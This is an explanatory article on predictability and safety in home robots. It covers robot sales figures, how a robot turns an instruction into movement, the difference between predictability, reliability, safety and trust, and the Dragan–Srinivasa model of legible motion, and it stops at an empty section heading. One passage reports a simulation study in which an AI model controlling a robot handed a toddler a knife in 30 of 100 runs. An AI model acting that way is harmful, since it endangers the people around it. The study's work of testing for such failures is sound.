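# Predictability and safety of autonomous mobile robots in homes

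## Robots in the home and how they decide what to do

A home robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves around or handles objects in a home without a person continuously steering it. Most home robots clean floors. Newer ones carry objects, keep people company or use arms to do chores, within reach of children, frail adults, guests and pets. Factories protect people from robots mainly by keeping them apart, which is impractical in a home. Researchers therefore want people to be able to anticipate what a home robot will do, and want the robot to do little damage when they fail to. The first property is predictability, and the second is part of safety. Writers on robots often confuse the two with each other and with reliability and trust.

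### Kinds of home robot

Most home robots are floor cleaners. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that more than 50 million Roombas, which are disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaners, have worked in private homes. These robots are low, light and slow, so when one takes a wrong turn, it usually just bumps into furniture.

Suppliers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, 37% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The federation counted sales from a sample of 238 service-robot suppliers and did not scale the figure up to the whole industry. It also strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's. Growth of 37% implies sales of about 25 million in 2024, but the federation's *Executive Summary World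 Robotics 2025* (2025) gave 20.1 million for that year, so comparing the two reports would give growth of 70%. The older report is still useful for proportions. Robots for domestic tasks, which include vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, made up 97% of consumer sales in 2024, while the federation registered only 536 robots for care at home.

Wheeled assistants are more capable. Amazon introduced the best-known one, Astro, in 2021. It is a knee-high robot with a screen for a face, a camera on a mast and a small cargo bin, but it has no arms, so a person has to load whatever it carries. Some companion robots don't move around. Realbotix is taking preorders for four armless, talking humanoid torsos that sit on a table and cost under $12,000 (Thompson, 2026, *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000*).

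Arms let a robot do more in a house, but they also give it more ways to hurt people. The cheapest two-armed robot for sale is probably the A3 from the startup NORI, which costs $1,688 and is due to ship in fall 2026. Each arm can lift 1.5 kilograms, and NORI lists fetching things from the fridge among the robot's chores.

Humanoids, with a head, two arms and usually two legs, get most of the attention but account for very few of the sales. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 full-size ones (taller than 140 centimetres) sold in 2025, or roughly one for every 4,900 consumer robots, and their makers intended them for commercial and professional work. Numbers have risen fast since. The trade site HumanoidMegaHub reports that Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, and that theme parks, shops and other public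 venues accounted for most of the recent growth. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, cite a projection of around 82,000 for the whole year, which would require more shipments in the fourth quarter than in the first three combined. The two figures may follow different counting rules, and neither is a good guide to how many humanoids are in homes.

Makers keep changing their dates for putting robots in homes. Tesla now aims to deliver its Optimus humanoid to customers in late 2027 and blames the delay on problems with its hands, durability and AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). The Chinese carmaker Xpeng expects its own humanoid to be in homes in one to two years (Poultney, 2026, *Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut*). UBTECH, another Chinese company, claimed 11,000 orders for its U1 before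 delivering any (TechNode, 2026, *UBTECH unveils consumer humanoid robot U1*). Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, expects robots to be part of daily life in five to ten years (quoted in Rachman et al.).

### Whether NEO has reached customers

1X's NEO is the humanoid robot closest to reaching ordinary buyers, but accounts of its status conflict, in large part because they use "available" and "in homes" loosely. 1X opened preorders on October 28, 2025, at $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment (Merritt, 2025, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). The Robot Report described NEO as "now available", meaning that buyers could preorder it, with the first units to ship in 2026.

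1X's fullest statement since then is *NEO Factory* (2026), dated April 30. In it, 1X reports that customers booked 10,000 NEOs in five days and that full-scale production has begun in Hayward, California. 1X also says that the robots being built at the time were going first to its own staff, for development and for testing in homes, and that some customers would get a NEO in 2026 and others later. heise online, in *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, also gave the end of 2026 as the target for the first private customers. On November 3, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called the robot "upcoming" and described 1X employees who enjoyed using a defective NEO head to control the television.

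So NEO had probably entered employees' homes by early November 2026 but not yet reached paying customers, though 1X still had some weeks to keep its promise. Employees know the machine and have a stake in its success, so their experience is a poor guide to how a visiting grandparent will get on with it.

Even after delivery, it would be unclear how much NEO can do alone. 1X says NEO can fetch items from the first day, and that a remote human operator can guide it through chores it has not learned. Its hands sense touch and control their force, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that robots still lack the reliable autonomy that everyday chores require.

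### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose a person in the living room asks a robot with arms to bring a cup from the kitchen. To do this, the robot needs sensing, planning, a policy and motor control.

A home robot first senses its surroundings. Microphones pick up the request, and software turns it into text. Cameras supply images, and some robots add lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances around the room. NEO has two wide-angle cameras that each take 90 images a second, directional microphones, and inertial sensors that register tilt and acceleration. NORI's A3 has a lidar with a 12-metre range and four cameras, including some on its grippers. The software uses this data to estimate where the robot, furniture and people are, and which shape on the counter is a cup. These estimates can be wrong. A clear glass appears in a camera image mostly as the counter behind it, and a child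 on the far side of a door does not appear at all.

Planning turns the request into a route and a series of steps: go to the kitchen, find a cup, grasp it, carry it upright, approach the sofa, and hand it over. Many plans satisfy the request because the person asked only for a cup. The robot could pass the coffee table on either side, take a cup from the cupboard or the drying rack, and finish by placing the cup in the person's hand or on the table.

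A step such as "grasp the cup" still leaves open how the fingers should move. That is the job of the policy, the rule that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Pagliarani and colleagues write it as

$$u = \pi_\theta(q, \dot{q}, z)$$

where $q$ stands for the positions of the robot's joints, $\dot{q}$ for their speeds, and $z$ for the rest of the context (the task, what the sensors report, the surroundings). The output $u$ is the command. The policy runs again and again, many times a second, so that if the cup starts to slip the next command can change. In a modern robot $\pi$ is often a neural network, and $\theta$ is the large set of numbers that training has adjusted. No engineer wrote down what the hand should do with this particular cup, and reading the code will not reveal it.

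Motor control carries out the command. A controller compares where each joint is with where it ought to be, or the force it exerts with the force it ought to exert, and adjusts the current to the motors to close the gap. It repeats this faster than the policy runs, typically hundreds of times a second or more. The result can still differ from the command, for reasons visible in the equation of motion that Pagliarani and colleagues use:

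$$M(q)\ddot{q} + h(q,\dot{q}) = B(q)u + \tau_c$$

The left side is the robot's inertia $M$ times its acceleration, plus a term $h$ for gravity, damping, springiness and similar effects. The right side is the forces that the motors produce from the command, $B(q)u$, plus the forces $\tau_c$ that arise when the robot touches something. The policy's output is therefore only one of the things that determine how the arm moves. A heavy moving arm will not stop the instant the command changes, and a person who leans on it also changes its motion.

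The four-part division is a textbook one, and newer systems blur it. A vision-language-action model is a policy trained to turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements, so there may be no separate plan to inspect. 1X (2026) describes a related approach for NEO, which starts from a model trained on internet video, refines it on robot data, and uses it to turn a request into actions, even with objects and places the robot has never encountered. A home robot needs that breadth, but it also means that the developer has not seen the robot do many of the things it will do.

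A person watching a home robot sees only its movement, so different causes can look the same. For example, the robot may stop in a kitchen doorway because its cameras failed to find a cup, its planner is working on a new route around the dog, or a motor overheated.

### How a home differs from a factory

The International Federation of Robotics reported in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that about five million industrial robots were at work in 2025. Most repeat a single task. A typical robot stands behind a fence with a gate that cuts the power when it opens. The parts it handles arrive in the same position every time, and the people nearby are trained. Where workers and robots share floor space, factories rely on separation distances and speed limits.

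Little of this carries over to the home. The hallway that was clear yesterday has a schoolbag in it today, the cup is in the dishwasher, and no operator is standing by. The factory's main protection would also keep the robot from doing its job, because a robot that halts whenever someone comes within two metres cannot hand anyone a cup. Pagliarani and colleagues argue more generally that a system built only to avoid contact may stop or withdraw so often that it cannot do useful work with people.

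The buyer of a home robot has chosen it and may have read the manual. NEO's buyer can also mark rooms that the robot must stay out of, according to The Robot Report. A cleaner, a dinner guest or a neighbour's four-year-old has not agreed to the robot and may not know what it is for. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore count bystanders as well as users among the people a robot has to suit. They add that a safety claim should specify the intended users, the task, the place, the kinds of contact allowed, and any assumption about training or protective equipment. A factory can require training and protective equipment, but a home robot's maker has to assume that people have neither and that the person in the robot's way may be a baby.

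### Five terms that come apart

Predictability is how well a person who knows the robot's task and surroundings can anticipate what it will do. Legibility, a related property, is how quickly and confidently a person who does not know the robot's goal can infer it from what the robot is doing. Researchers have formal measures for both.

Reliability is how often the robot does its task correctly under stated conditions. A high percentage can still mean many mistakes. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot which makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Similarly, if fetching the cup takes 20 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of success, and any failed step ruins the task, the robot succeeds about 82% of the time.

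Reliability and predictability are different properties, though Rachman and colleagues move straight from reliability to the remark that people must be able to predict a robot's behaviour in order to use it, as though the two were the same. If one robot drops one cup in a hundred at random, and another drops only cups with wet handles, which are also one in a hundred, the robots are equally reliable. But a household can learn to anticipate only the second robot's failures, and can prevent them by drying the handles.

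Safety means keeping the chance and severity of harm within limits set for the particular people and place. A robot arm moving at a given speed may therefore be safe around a healthy adult but unsafe around someone with brittle bones.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the robot when the outcome is uncertain, while trustworthiness is the set of properties that make relying on the robot appropriate. Either can change without the other. For example, a friendly face may raise trust before the robot has done anything to earn it. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that trustworthiness requires safety, behaviour that people can anticipate and interpret, and an accurate impression of what the robot can do. They propose this as a way to define the goal and leave its validation to future research.

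A robot can be predictable and still be unsafe. Suppose it closes its hand with the same excessive force every time it takes back an empty cup, pinching any finger still on the handle. Even if everyone in the house knows this, the robot still injures a frail adult who cannot let go fast enough.

A robot with soft, light arms and a low top speed is safe, since it could hardly bruise anyone, but its behavior can still be baffling. It might bring someone a cup, half extend an arm, draw it back, circle the table and extend the arm again. The person cannot tell whether to reach out or wait for the robot to set the cup down.

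A third robot delivers the cup correctly 999 times in 1,000, but it comes up fast from behind the sofa. Pagliarani and colleagues note that close, rapid approaches can startle people, and a single unexplained lunge may outweigh many uneventful trials. After one such lunge, the owner goes back to fetching her own cups. Whether she is wrong to distrust the robot depends on what caused the lunge. Calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the robot can do, would require her to know the cause, and the delivery record does not show it.

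## The argument that people must be able to predict a home robot

If a home robot lunges once without explanation, its owner may go back to fetching her own cups even though the robot works. This is one reason some roboticists treat predictability as a requirement. Rachman and colleagues consider it a condition of using a robot at all. Pagliarani and colleagues claim that a robot can be safe and good at its task and still not be trustworthy, if someone has to watch it continuously or if it moves unpredictably or abruptly.

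Spelled out in steps, the reasoning behind such claims is roughly this:

1. People avoid harm partly by anticipating what the things near them will do.
2. Residents cannot supervise a robot all day.
3. A robot that needs constant watching saves no labour.
4. Bystanders, children and frail people bear much of the cost when a robot does something surprising.
5. Therefore, people must be able to predict what a home robot will do.

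Only premise 1 is about anticipating what the robot will do. Premises 2 and 3 would equally support using a robot so reliable, or so harmless, that nobody needs to anticipate its actions. The argument therefore works only if anticipating a robot's actions protects people in ways that reliability and physical safety don't.

### Avoiding harm by anticipating it

Premise 1 comes more from everyday observation than from experiments, but it is hard to dispute. Someone carrying soup across a kitchen guesses where everyone else is heading and steers around them. *The trustworthy and acceptable HRI checklist (TA-HRI)* (Kraus, Babel and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to people and robots that work together. Each should know what the other is doing and plans to do, which gives both "a certain predictability".

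Some robots seem to be safe without being predictable. Few owners could say where a robot vacuum cleaner will turn next, and it rarely hurts anyone. Moving slowly partly makes up for a robot's unpredictability, because it gives people time to react. In a 2005 study by Dautenhahn, Woods and colleagues, *What is a Robot Companion*, the human-sized research robot PeopleBot moved at between 0.2 and 0.8 metres per second. It takes ten seconds to cover two metres at the lower speed, so a person who looks up can step aside, but only two and a half seconds at the higher speed.

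This objection is right about vacuum cleaners, and it shows that not every movement of every home robot has to be predictable. But it covers fewer machines than it seems to. A slow, disc-shaped robot behind someone's heels can trip them, and the fall can injure them. A light arm can scald someone if it is holding a pan of boiling water. Pagliarani and colleagues add that even a soft-looking robot can deliver a harmful load through speed, inertia or a narrow edge, so a gentle appearance doesn't settle whether limits on contact are enough. A robot too slow and weak to hurt anyone in any circumstances probably can't carry a full laundry basket.

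People also live with toddlers and dogs, which are unpredictable. *Toward Acceptable Domestic Robots* (Young, Hawkins and colleagues) compares using a robot to dealing with a living thing, since a robot may move unexpectedly and people have to follow its motion cues. If households can manage toddlers and dogs, it isn't obvious why a robot should have to be more predictable.

People can live with toddlers and dogs partly because both are fairly predictable in the ways that matter most. A parent can't say which toy a two-year-old will grab next, but knows that the child can't lift the sofa and will head for the stairs if the gate is open. Most adults know what a growl means, and experience with one dog carries over to the next. Robots don't yet have shared signals of this kind. Pagliarani and colleagues propose standardising them, as traffic signals are, so that people don't have to learn new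 ones for each model.

The comparison also leaves out that parents watch toddlers almost constantly and that dogs sometimes bite people. Households accept the work and the risk because they want the child or the dog, whereas they buy a robot largely to have less work.

### Watching a robot all day

Residents sleep, go out and have other things to do, so premise 2 is nearly self-evident. A company can supply a supervisor to pay attention in the resident's place. 1X does this with NEO's remote operators, who are its own employees according to *Humanoid home robots are on the market* (Sandoval, 2026).

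Premise 2 complicates the conclusion, because a resident who isn't watching the robot can't read its movements. When she comes out of the bathroom, she has to know already, or see at a glance, whether it is likely to be in the hallway and what it will do when they meet. Much of a robot's predictability to residents must therefore come from stable habits, such as entering certain rooms at certain hours for certain jobs.

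Dautenhahn and colleagues made the point in premise 3 two decades ago, arguing that a device that needs constant supervision is no longer an aid, but at best an interface to the task and at worst something that slows the user down. For example, if an owner could empty a dishwasher in five minutes but has to stand over a robot that takes 40, she loses 35 minutes.

Premise 3 is too strong as stated. A feeding robot is worth having for a person who cannot lift a spoon, even if he watches it throughout the meal, because it gives him independence. Many such users also want to stay involved. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on robot-assisted feeding and navigation in which users preferred to be in control at certain points. The premise does hold for chores that people could do themselves, which are most of what home robot makers advertise.

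People can also watch the robot only during risky jobs. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot putting a vase on a shelf. The owner can leave the room if the robot nearly always succeeds, or stay if it often fails. If she knows that it tends to drop things, she can be ready to catch the vase.

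Their experiment suggests that people find this hard. The researchers recruited 112 people online, excluded 11, and showed each of the rest 16 kitchen tasks that robot arms had attempted in published research, such as moving an eggplant from a sink to a pot. Before each task, participants saw some combination of the robot's estimated chance of success, its most likely way of failing, and the record of successes and failures on a similar task. They said how confident they were, then watched a video of a success or a failure. The researchers chose the video at random, with the chance of showing a success equal to the robot's real success rate.

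Only the estimated chance of success made forecasts significantly more accurate, and participants who had it were right 61.9% of the time. This is a poor result, because the robots succeeded at about 66% of attempts on average, so always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate. The comparison is a little unfair, since Sheidlower and colleagues inferred the forecasts from ratings of confidence and counted "neutral" as a forecast of failure. But the "estimates" were measured success rates, and a robot's own estimates would probably be worse. People who want to save labour by watching selectively will need more information than a percentage.

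### When predictability costs labour too

If the purpose of a home robot is to save work, strict predictability can defeat that purpose. A washing machine is extremely predictable, partly because it does so little. Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2022) argue in *Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home* that nobody can program an assistive robot with every function in advance, because each person in care has different needs and those needs change, so the robot has to learn some things on site. Their paper proposes experiments and reports no results, but the point about programming is plausible by itself. Pagliarani and colleagues also accept that greater adaptability may make a robot more capable and less predictable.

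The objection is strong against a requirement that a robot always move in the same way, but weaker against the definition of predictability used here, which concerns what people expect. If a robot learns that a family keeps its cups in the left-hand cupboard, its behaviour changes, but the family will find it easier to anticipate. The robot becomes harder to anticipate when it learns something that nobody in the house knows about.

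Yang and colleagues found some evidence that it matters who directs the adaptation. They described four versions of the same robot to 21 people: one fully autonomous, one that learned from the user's demonstrations and then acted on its own, one that a hired professional drove remotely, and one that the user drove. Participants rated their sense of agency (the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results) with six questions on a five-point scale, including one about how predictable the outcomes would be. In the fitted statistical model, autonomy alone lowered the score by 0.865 points and involving a third party lowered it by 1.996, but when both were present, an interaction raised it by 0.980. The robot that the user taught therefore scores about 0.9 points below the one the user drives, while the fully autonomous robot, which the manufacturer programmed, scores about 1.9 points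 below.

So people may keep much of their sense of control while a robot acts alone, as long as they taught it what to do. But the sample was small, everyone in it was under 35, and they were judging descriptions and a 90-second video. The average also doesn't show how much of the difference came from the question about predictability.

Developers can also make a robot favour predictability only in some situations. For a robot that hands a cup of water to a hospital patient, Pagliarani and colleagues suggest training it to favour predictable motion when it is unsure how people will move, and speed when people are far enough away and their movements are clearer. A home robot trained this way would lose some speed around people but very little in an empty kitchen.

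### What the 99% sum leaves out

Rachman and colleagues calculate that if a share $p = 0.99$ of $n = 10{,}000$ movements a day are right, $n(1-p) = 100$ are errors. They add that such errors could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. Over 16 waking hours, 100 errors come to about one every ten minutes, and no resident could stand ready for each of them, so the calculation is good support for premise 2.

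The numbers are hypothetical, and they are a poor measure of danger because most errors are harmless. In a second study, Sheidlower and colleagues had 14 people in a university lobby watch a robot arm put cans of soup on a shelf. Sometimes the arm hovered over a can without gripping it, pushed the can into the shelf, or dropped it on the table. Hovering wastes only a few seconds, but dropping a can at home could cause damage, and one participant worried about their ceramic tile floor.

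If a share $h$ of errors hurts somebody, the robot causes

$$n(1-p)h$$

injuries a day. With 100 errors a day and an $h$ of one in 100, it hurts someone daily. With an $h$ of one in 100,000, it hurts someone about once in three years. The same 99% is compatible with both, and a buyer who knows only $p$ cannot tell which robot she has.

Errors are also unevenly spread. Across the 16 tasks in the online study, success rates averaged 66% with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so the robots did some tasks far more dependably than others. Unevenness can help a household, which can stop giving the robot the job it keeps getting wrong. But errors may also cluster in unfamiliar conditions, such as a birthday party with balloons on the floor and six extra children, when a mistake is most likely to hit someone. (Errors also compound over a long task, which the sum ignores.)

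Finally, a robot can cause harm even when it makes every movement correctly. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put five of the AI company Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models, which were not built for robots, in control of a simulated robot. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and it may have made every movement correctly. When the researchers described the same kinds of situation in text, the models were nearly always harmless, but when controlling the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings. The tests were designed to bring out failures, so 30% is not an estimate for real homes. Still, the result shows why counting correct movements is a poor measure of what a parent needs to anticipate.

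### Who bears the cost of a surprise

Premise 4 is right about who is likely to suffer. Ulanoff (2026), in *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, describes a video of a humanoid accidentally kicking a child in the chest. One video doesn't show how often this happens, but the same kick would probably have hit an adult's leg.

Frail people have further reasons to worry. *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance* (Radka, Layne and Cakmak, 2025) reports two online studies in which a total of 76 people saw AI-generated pictures of robots helping older adults. Participants objected most strongly to the picture of a humanoid carrying someone on the stairs. They feared that it would trip, lean too far back, glitch or run out of battery, although the instructions allowed them to assume that the robots had been extensively tested and approved by the US Food and Drug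 Administration. Radka and colleagues also asked a panel of six people with disabilities whether they would want a humanoid to help them with everyday tasks, and all six said no. The headline of PC Gamer's article *It has to be 100 percent safe because I cannot escape it* comes from a panellist with experience of robotic assistance, whom Cakmak quotes.

That remark points to a weakness in the argument, because anticipating what a robot will do protects only people who can act on it. A person being carried upstairs by a robot gains nothing from foreseeing that it will stumble, and a baby on a play mat won't foresee what a robot will do. Pagliarani and colleagues list a person's capacity to recoil among the factors that determine the severity of an injury, and these people have little of it. Premise 4 is therefore a strong reason to make robots physically safe but a weaker reason to make them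 predictable.

When predictability protects people who can't move away, it usually does so by letting someone else step in. A father who knows that the robot collects laundry from the nursery at six can pick the baby up before then. A carer who can see that the robot is about to lift her patient can tell it to stop. This works only if the carer is there and can predict what the robot will do.

### What people say they want

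After trials with PeopleBot in a mock living room, Dautenhahn and colleagues asked 28 adults at the University of Hertfordshire how predictable they would want a robot companion's behaviour to be. The participants were students, academics and researchers, and half had a background in technology. Of these, 54% wanted the behaviour to be highly predictable, 36% wanted it to be predictable and 11% were neutral. A smaller majority (71%) wanted the robot to be controllable or highly controllable. Just under 40% liked the idea of having such a robot at home, compared with 82% for computer technology. Nearly all (96%) wanted it to vacuum, and 11% wanted it to look after their children.

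These answers are less informative than they look. Participants didn't have to give up speed, money or abilities in exchange for predictability. They may also have understood "predictable" to mean "reliable", and 28 people at one university aren't a representative sample of the public.

Larger and later surveys have better samples, but their questions are less relevant to predictability. YouGov's *Two in five Americans are interested in having a household robot* reports that 38% of 1,247 US adults polled in January 2025 were interested in one. Their most common worries were cost (60%), reliability and performance (49%), privacy and data security (48%) and the safety of family members (43%). Predictability was not among the concerns YouGov reported. Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users* describes a survey of 4,890 older adults, relatives, care staff and robot developers,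 which found people open to care robots at home when privacy, safety and trust are assured. These large surveys are good evidence that people want robots to be reliable and safe, but they don't show whether people want to be able to predict them.

*Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026) reports what people wanted from robotic furniture that would help older adults stay in their own homes. They often wanted it to ask for confirmation before closing a drawer or moving, partly to avoid surprises and injuries, and they wanted it to say where it would go and why. They were happy for it to take the initiative when their hands were full or during routines such as taking medication, but otherwise wanted it to wait for a request.

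The participants in Radka and colleagues' studies also tended to prefer robots built for one job. In the second study, 58.3% made special-purpose robots their first choice overall and 36.5% chose the humanoid. The participants mostly explained their preference by practicality, cost, size and reliability, so it is weak evidence that they valued predictability, even though a stairlift is easier to predict than a humanoid because it can only go up and down.

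### Which behaviour, to whom, and how exactly

One objection to the conclusion is that a robot can be predictably bad, like one that pinches fingers every time it takes back a cup. This shows that predictability is not enough, but the argument makes it only one requirement among others.

The premises support a narrower claim than "people must be able to predict what a home robot will do". When a surprise could injure someone or do damage that is hard to undo, the people who can act must be able to predict the robot's behavior precisely enough to act in time.

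The argument applies to approaching people, crossing their path, touching them, handing things over, carrying anything hot or sharp, and dealing with food or medicine. Yang and colleagues found that participants gave much more weight to their own control when the stakes rose, for instance when the robot was preparing a snack for a child with allergies. The argument also applies to what the robot does when something goes wrong. Pagliarani and colleagues want fallback behaviour (such as stopping, backing away or asking for help) to be simple and recognisable, and they want motion to become more predictable as the robot becomes less certain. People don't need to predict minor details, such as the order in which the robot dusts the shelves.

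The people who need to anticipate what the robot will do know different amounts about it. A dinner guest has never seen the robot, so its movements near people have to make sense to a stranger. A resident can learn its routines and typical mistakes, and can decide which jobs to give it. A baby or someone who cannot get out of the way depends on a carer to predict the robot. When no carer is near, the robot has to be physically safe or keep its distance.

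How exactly people must be able to predict a robot depends on what they have to decide. A guest who meets a robot two metres away in a hallway, coming at 0.8 metres per second, has two and a half seconds to learn whether it will stop and on which side it will pass, but she doesn't need to know its path to the centimetre. Someone taking a cup from a robot needs to know where the cup will be and when the hand will let go. The parent of a child with a peanut allergy needs to know only that the robot will not use peanuts, but must be almost certain of it. For a robot vacuum cleaner, it is enough to know that it starts at ten and stays out of the nursery.

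## Anticipating a robot's movements

A resident who has asked a robot for a cup knows its goal and has to guess how its arm will move, while a guest who sees the arm move has to guess the goal. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) modeled both guesses mathematically in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. They call motion predictable when it makes the resident's guess easy and legible when it makes the guest's guess easy. Their model implies that expected motion sometimes makes a robot's intentions unclear, although roboticists had tended to assume that it would make them clear.

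### A model of the observer

The model borrows an assumption from psychology: people expect others to act efficiently. An observer who knows that a hand is going to a cup expects it to take the cheapest path, where a cost function $C$ measures how inefficient each path is. The observer can imagine other paths too, but finds them exponentially less probable as their cost rises. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, therefore score predictability as

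$$\text{Predictability}(\xi)=\exp(-C[\xi])$$

where $\xi$ is the path, meaning the robot's position at every moment of the movement. For the cost they mostly use half the squared speed, added up over time:

$$C[\xi]=\tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^T |\dot{\xi}(t)|^2\,dt$$

Here $T$ is the duration and $\dot{\xi}(t)$ is the velocity at time $t$. For a given duration, a straight line at constant speed minimizes this expression.

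An observer who doesn't know the goal has seen only the part of the path from the start $S$ to the current position $Q$. Bayes' rule turns that part into a belief about each possible goal $G$:

$$P(G\mid \xi_{S\to Q})=\frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}]-V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\,P(G)$$

In this formula, $C[\xi_{S\to Q}]$ is the cost of the path so far, $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest cost of reaching $G$ from $Q$, and $V_G(S)$ is the lowest cost of reaching $G$ from $S$. $P(G)$ is the observer's belief before the robot moved, and $Z$ makes the beliefs add up to one. The fraction compares the trip the robot seems to be making with the best trip to $G$. If the robot has taken a detour on the way to $G$, the fraction is small and the belief drops.

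Legibility is the average belief in the true goal $G^*$ over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi)=\frac{\int_0^T P(G^*\mid \xi_{S\to \xi(t)})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt}$$

The weight $f(t)$ falls with time. A simple choice is $f(t)=T-t$.

### Two cups side by side

Suppose two cups stand 10 centimetres apart. A robot's hand starts 40 centimetres back from the midpoint between them and is going for the right-hand cup. It can reach directly, or along a curve that bulges to the right. Measure lengths in units of 10 centimetres, let the reach last one unit of time, and let the observer begin by thinking the two cups equally likely. (The curve adds a sideways offset of $3t(1-t)$ units to the direct path.)

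The belief depends only on the cost of finishing the trip to each cup, because the cost of the path already travelled and the cost of the lowest-cost complete trip are the same for both cups and cancel out of the formula. With half the time left, the cost of finishing equals the square of the remaining distance.

Halfway through the direct reach, the hand is only 2.5 centimetres to the right of centre. Finishing at the right cup would cost $0.25^2+2^2\approx 4.06$, and finishing at the left cup would cost $0.75^2+2^2\approx 4.56$. The observer's belief in the right cup is

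$$\frac{e^{-4.06}}{e^{-4.06}+e^{-4.56}}\approx 0.62$$

Halfway along the curve, the hand is 10 centimetres to the right of centre. The two costs are now 4.25 and 6.25, and the belief rises to 0.88.

| | Direct reach | Curved reach |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the right cup, halfway | 62% | 88% |
| Belief in the left cup, halfway | 38% | 12% |
| Legibility of the whole reach | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Total cost | 8.125 | 9.625 |
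| Predictability, relative to the direct reach | 1 | 0.22 |

The curve is more legible because it would be a poor way to reach the left cup, but less predictable because it is a slightly wasteful way to reach the right one. The extra penalty of 1.5 multiplies the predictability score by $e^{-1.5}$, or 0.22. The choice of units, which sets how strictly the observer expects efficiency, affects the exact percentages but not which path is more legible or more predictable.

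Dragan and Srinivasa start from the direct path to an object and adjust it repeatedly to raise its legibility score. This makes the path bulge to one side, although the robot was never programmed to exaggerate. The bulge grows as the objects get closer together. With three objects in a row, though, the most legible way to reach the middle one is straight ahead, since a bulge to either side would suggest one of the others. A crowded kitchen counter therefore limits how clearly an arm's path can show its goal. The method can also send the hand much closer to an obstacle than people expect if that helps to tell the goals apart, and the added legibility isn't worth the risk when the obstacle is a lamp or a child's head.

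### Tests with videos

The 2013 experiment used a task much like the one with the cups. Dragan and her colleagues recruited 432 people online and showed them videos in which a simulated dot, a human, or a two-armed mobile robot called HERB reached for one of two nearby objects. To measure predictability, the researchers told some participants the goal, had them draw the path they expected, then showed them a video and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale how well it matched. To measure legibility, they asked other participants to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal.

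On average, people rated the direct path 0.8 points closer to what they had expected. The curved path did better on a score that combined speed with correctness, by 6.75 to 5.73, where random guessing would have earned about 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant, but each accounted for only about 2% of the variation in people's answers. (For the human's motion, the 2014 paper counts the predictability result as a success but prints a p-value of 0.28, which is probably a misprint for 0.028.)

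The predictability result did not hold for HERB, the only real robot of the three. Participants found its curved reach at least as expected as its direct one. When the researchers asked five new people how HERB would move, they got five different answers. One thought the hand was so big that it would come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object, and another expected the arm to move one joint at a time.

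Exaggeration also has a limit. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) tested increasingly inefficient paths for the dot. According to the 2014 paper, which retells the study with 297 usable responses, people inferred the goal faster as the path bulged more, until the score levelled off. The researchers then showed 90 people the first half of a path and asked where the dot was going. Those who saw the widest swing were less confident than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither object. The formula does not predict this, because in it a wider swing always strengthens the belief in the correct goal, whereas people start to wonder whether the machine is broken. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient the robot's path can be.

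### Working beside HERB

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people fill tea orders alongside the robot HERB instead of watching it on video. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Each participant did this with predictable motion, legible motion, and "functional" motion, which only had to reach the cup without a collision and often took an indirect path.

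When two possible cups stood close together, participants identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. However, the whole task didn't become significantly quicker. Some participants guessed correctly but then glanced back at the robot to check, and so lost some of the time they had gained.

People felt no safer with legible motion than with predictable motion, but they rated both well above functional motion for safety and comfort. The researchers widened that gap somewhat by choosing the most misleading of several functional paths. Still, the results suggest that people feel safer mainly when a robot avoids erratic movement, and that making its goal obvious adds little.

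Participants who found legible motion easier to work with also rated it as closer to what they had expected, and their ratings of predictability and legibility were highly correlated (0.91). Dragan, Bauman and colleagues suspected that people were rationalising, so they ran an online follow-up in which 16 people only had to say which of two motions matched their expectations. About 70% of the choices were for the predictable motion. This is weak evidence for their suspicion, because the test probably treated several choices by the same person as independent. One choice per person could not have produced the reported p-value of 0.0251.

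This result is a reason for caution with questionnaires, because a household that calls its robot predictable may only mean that the robot is easy to work with. Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, also warn that laypeople may not separate the two ideas as researchers do. Nevertheless, in the 26-question scale they developed with 1,223 participants across three languages, questions about illegibility and questions about predictability formed separate groups. However, participants in the study that first produced those groups judged pictures of a robot heading to a charging station and had no task to coordinate with it.

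### When people don't expect efficiency

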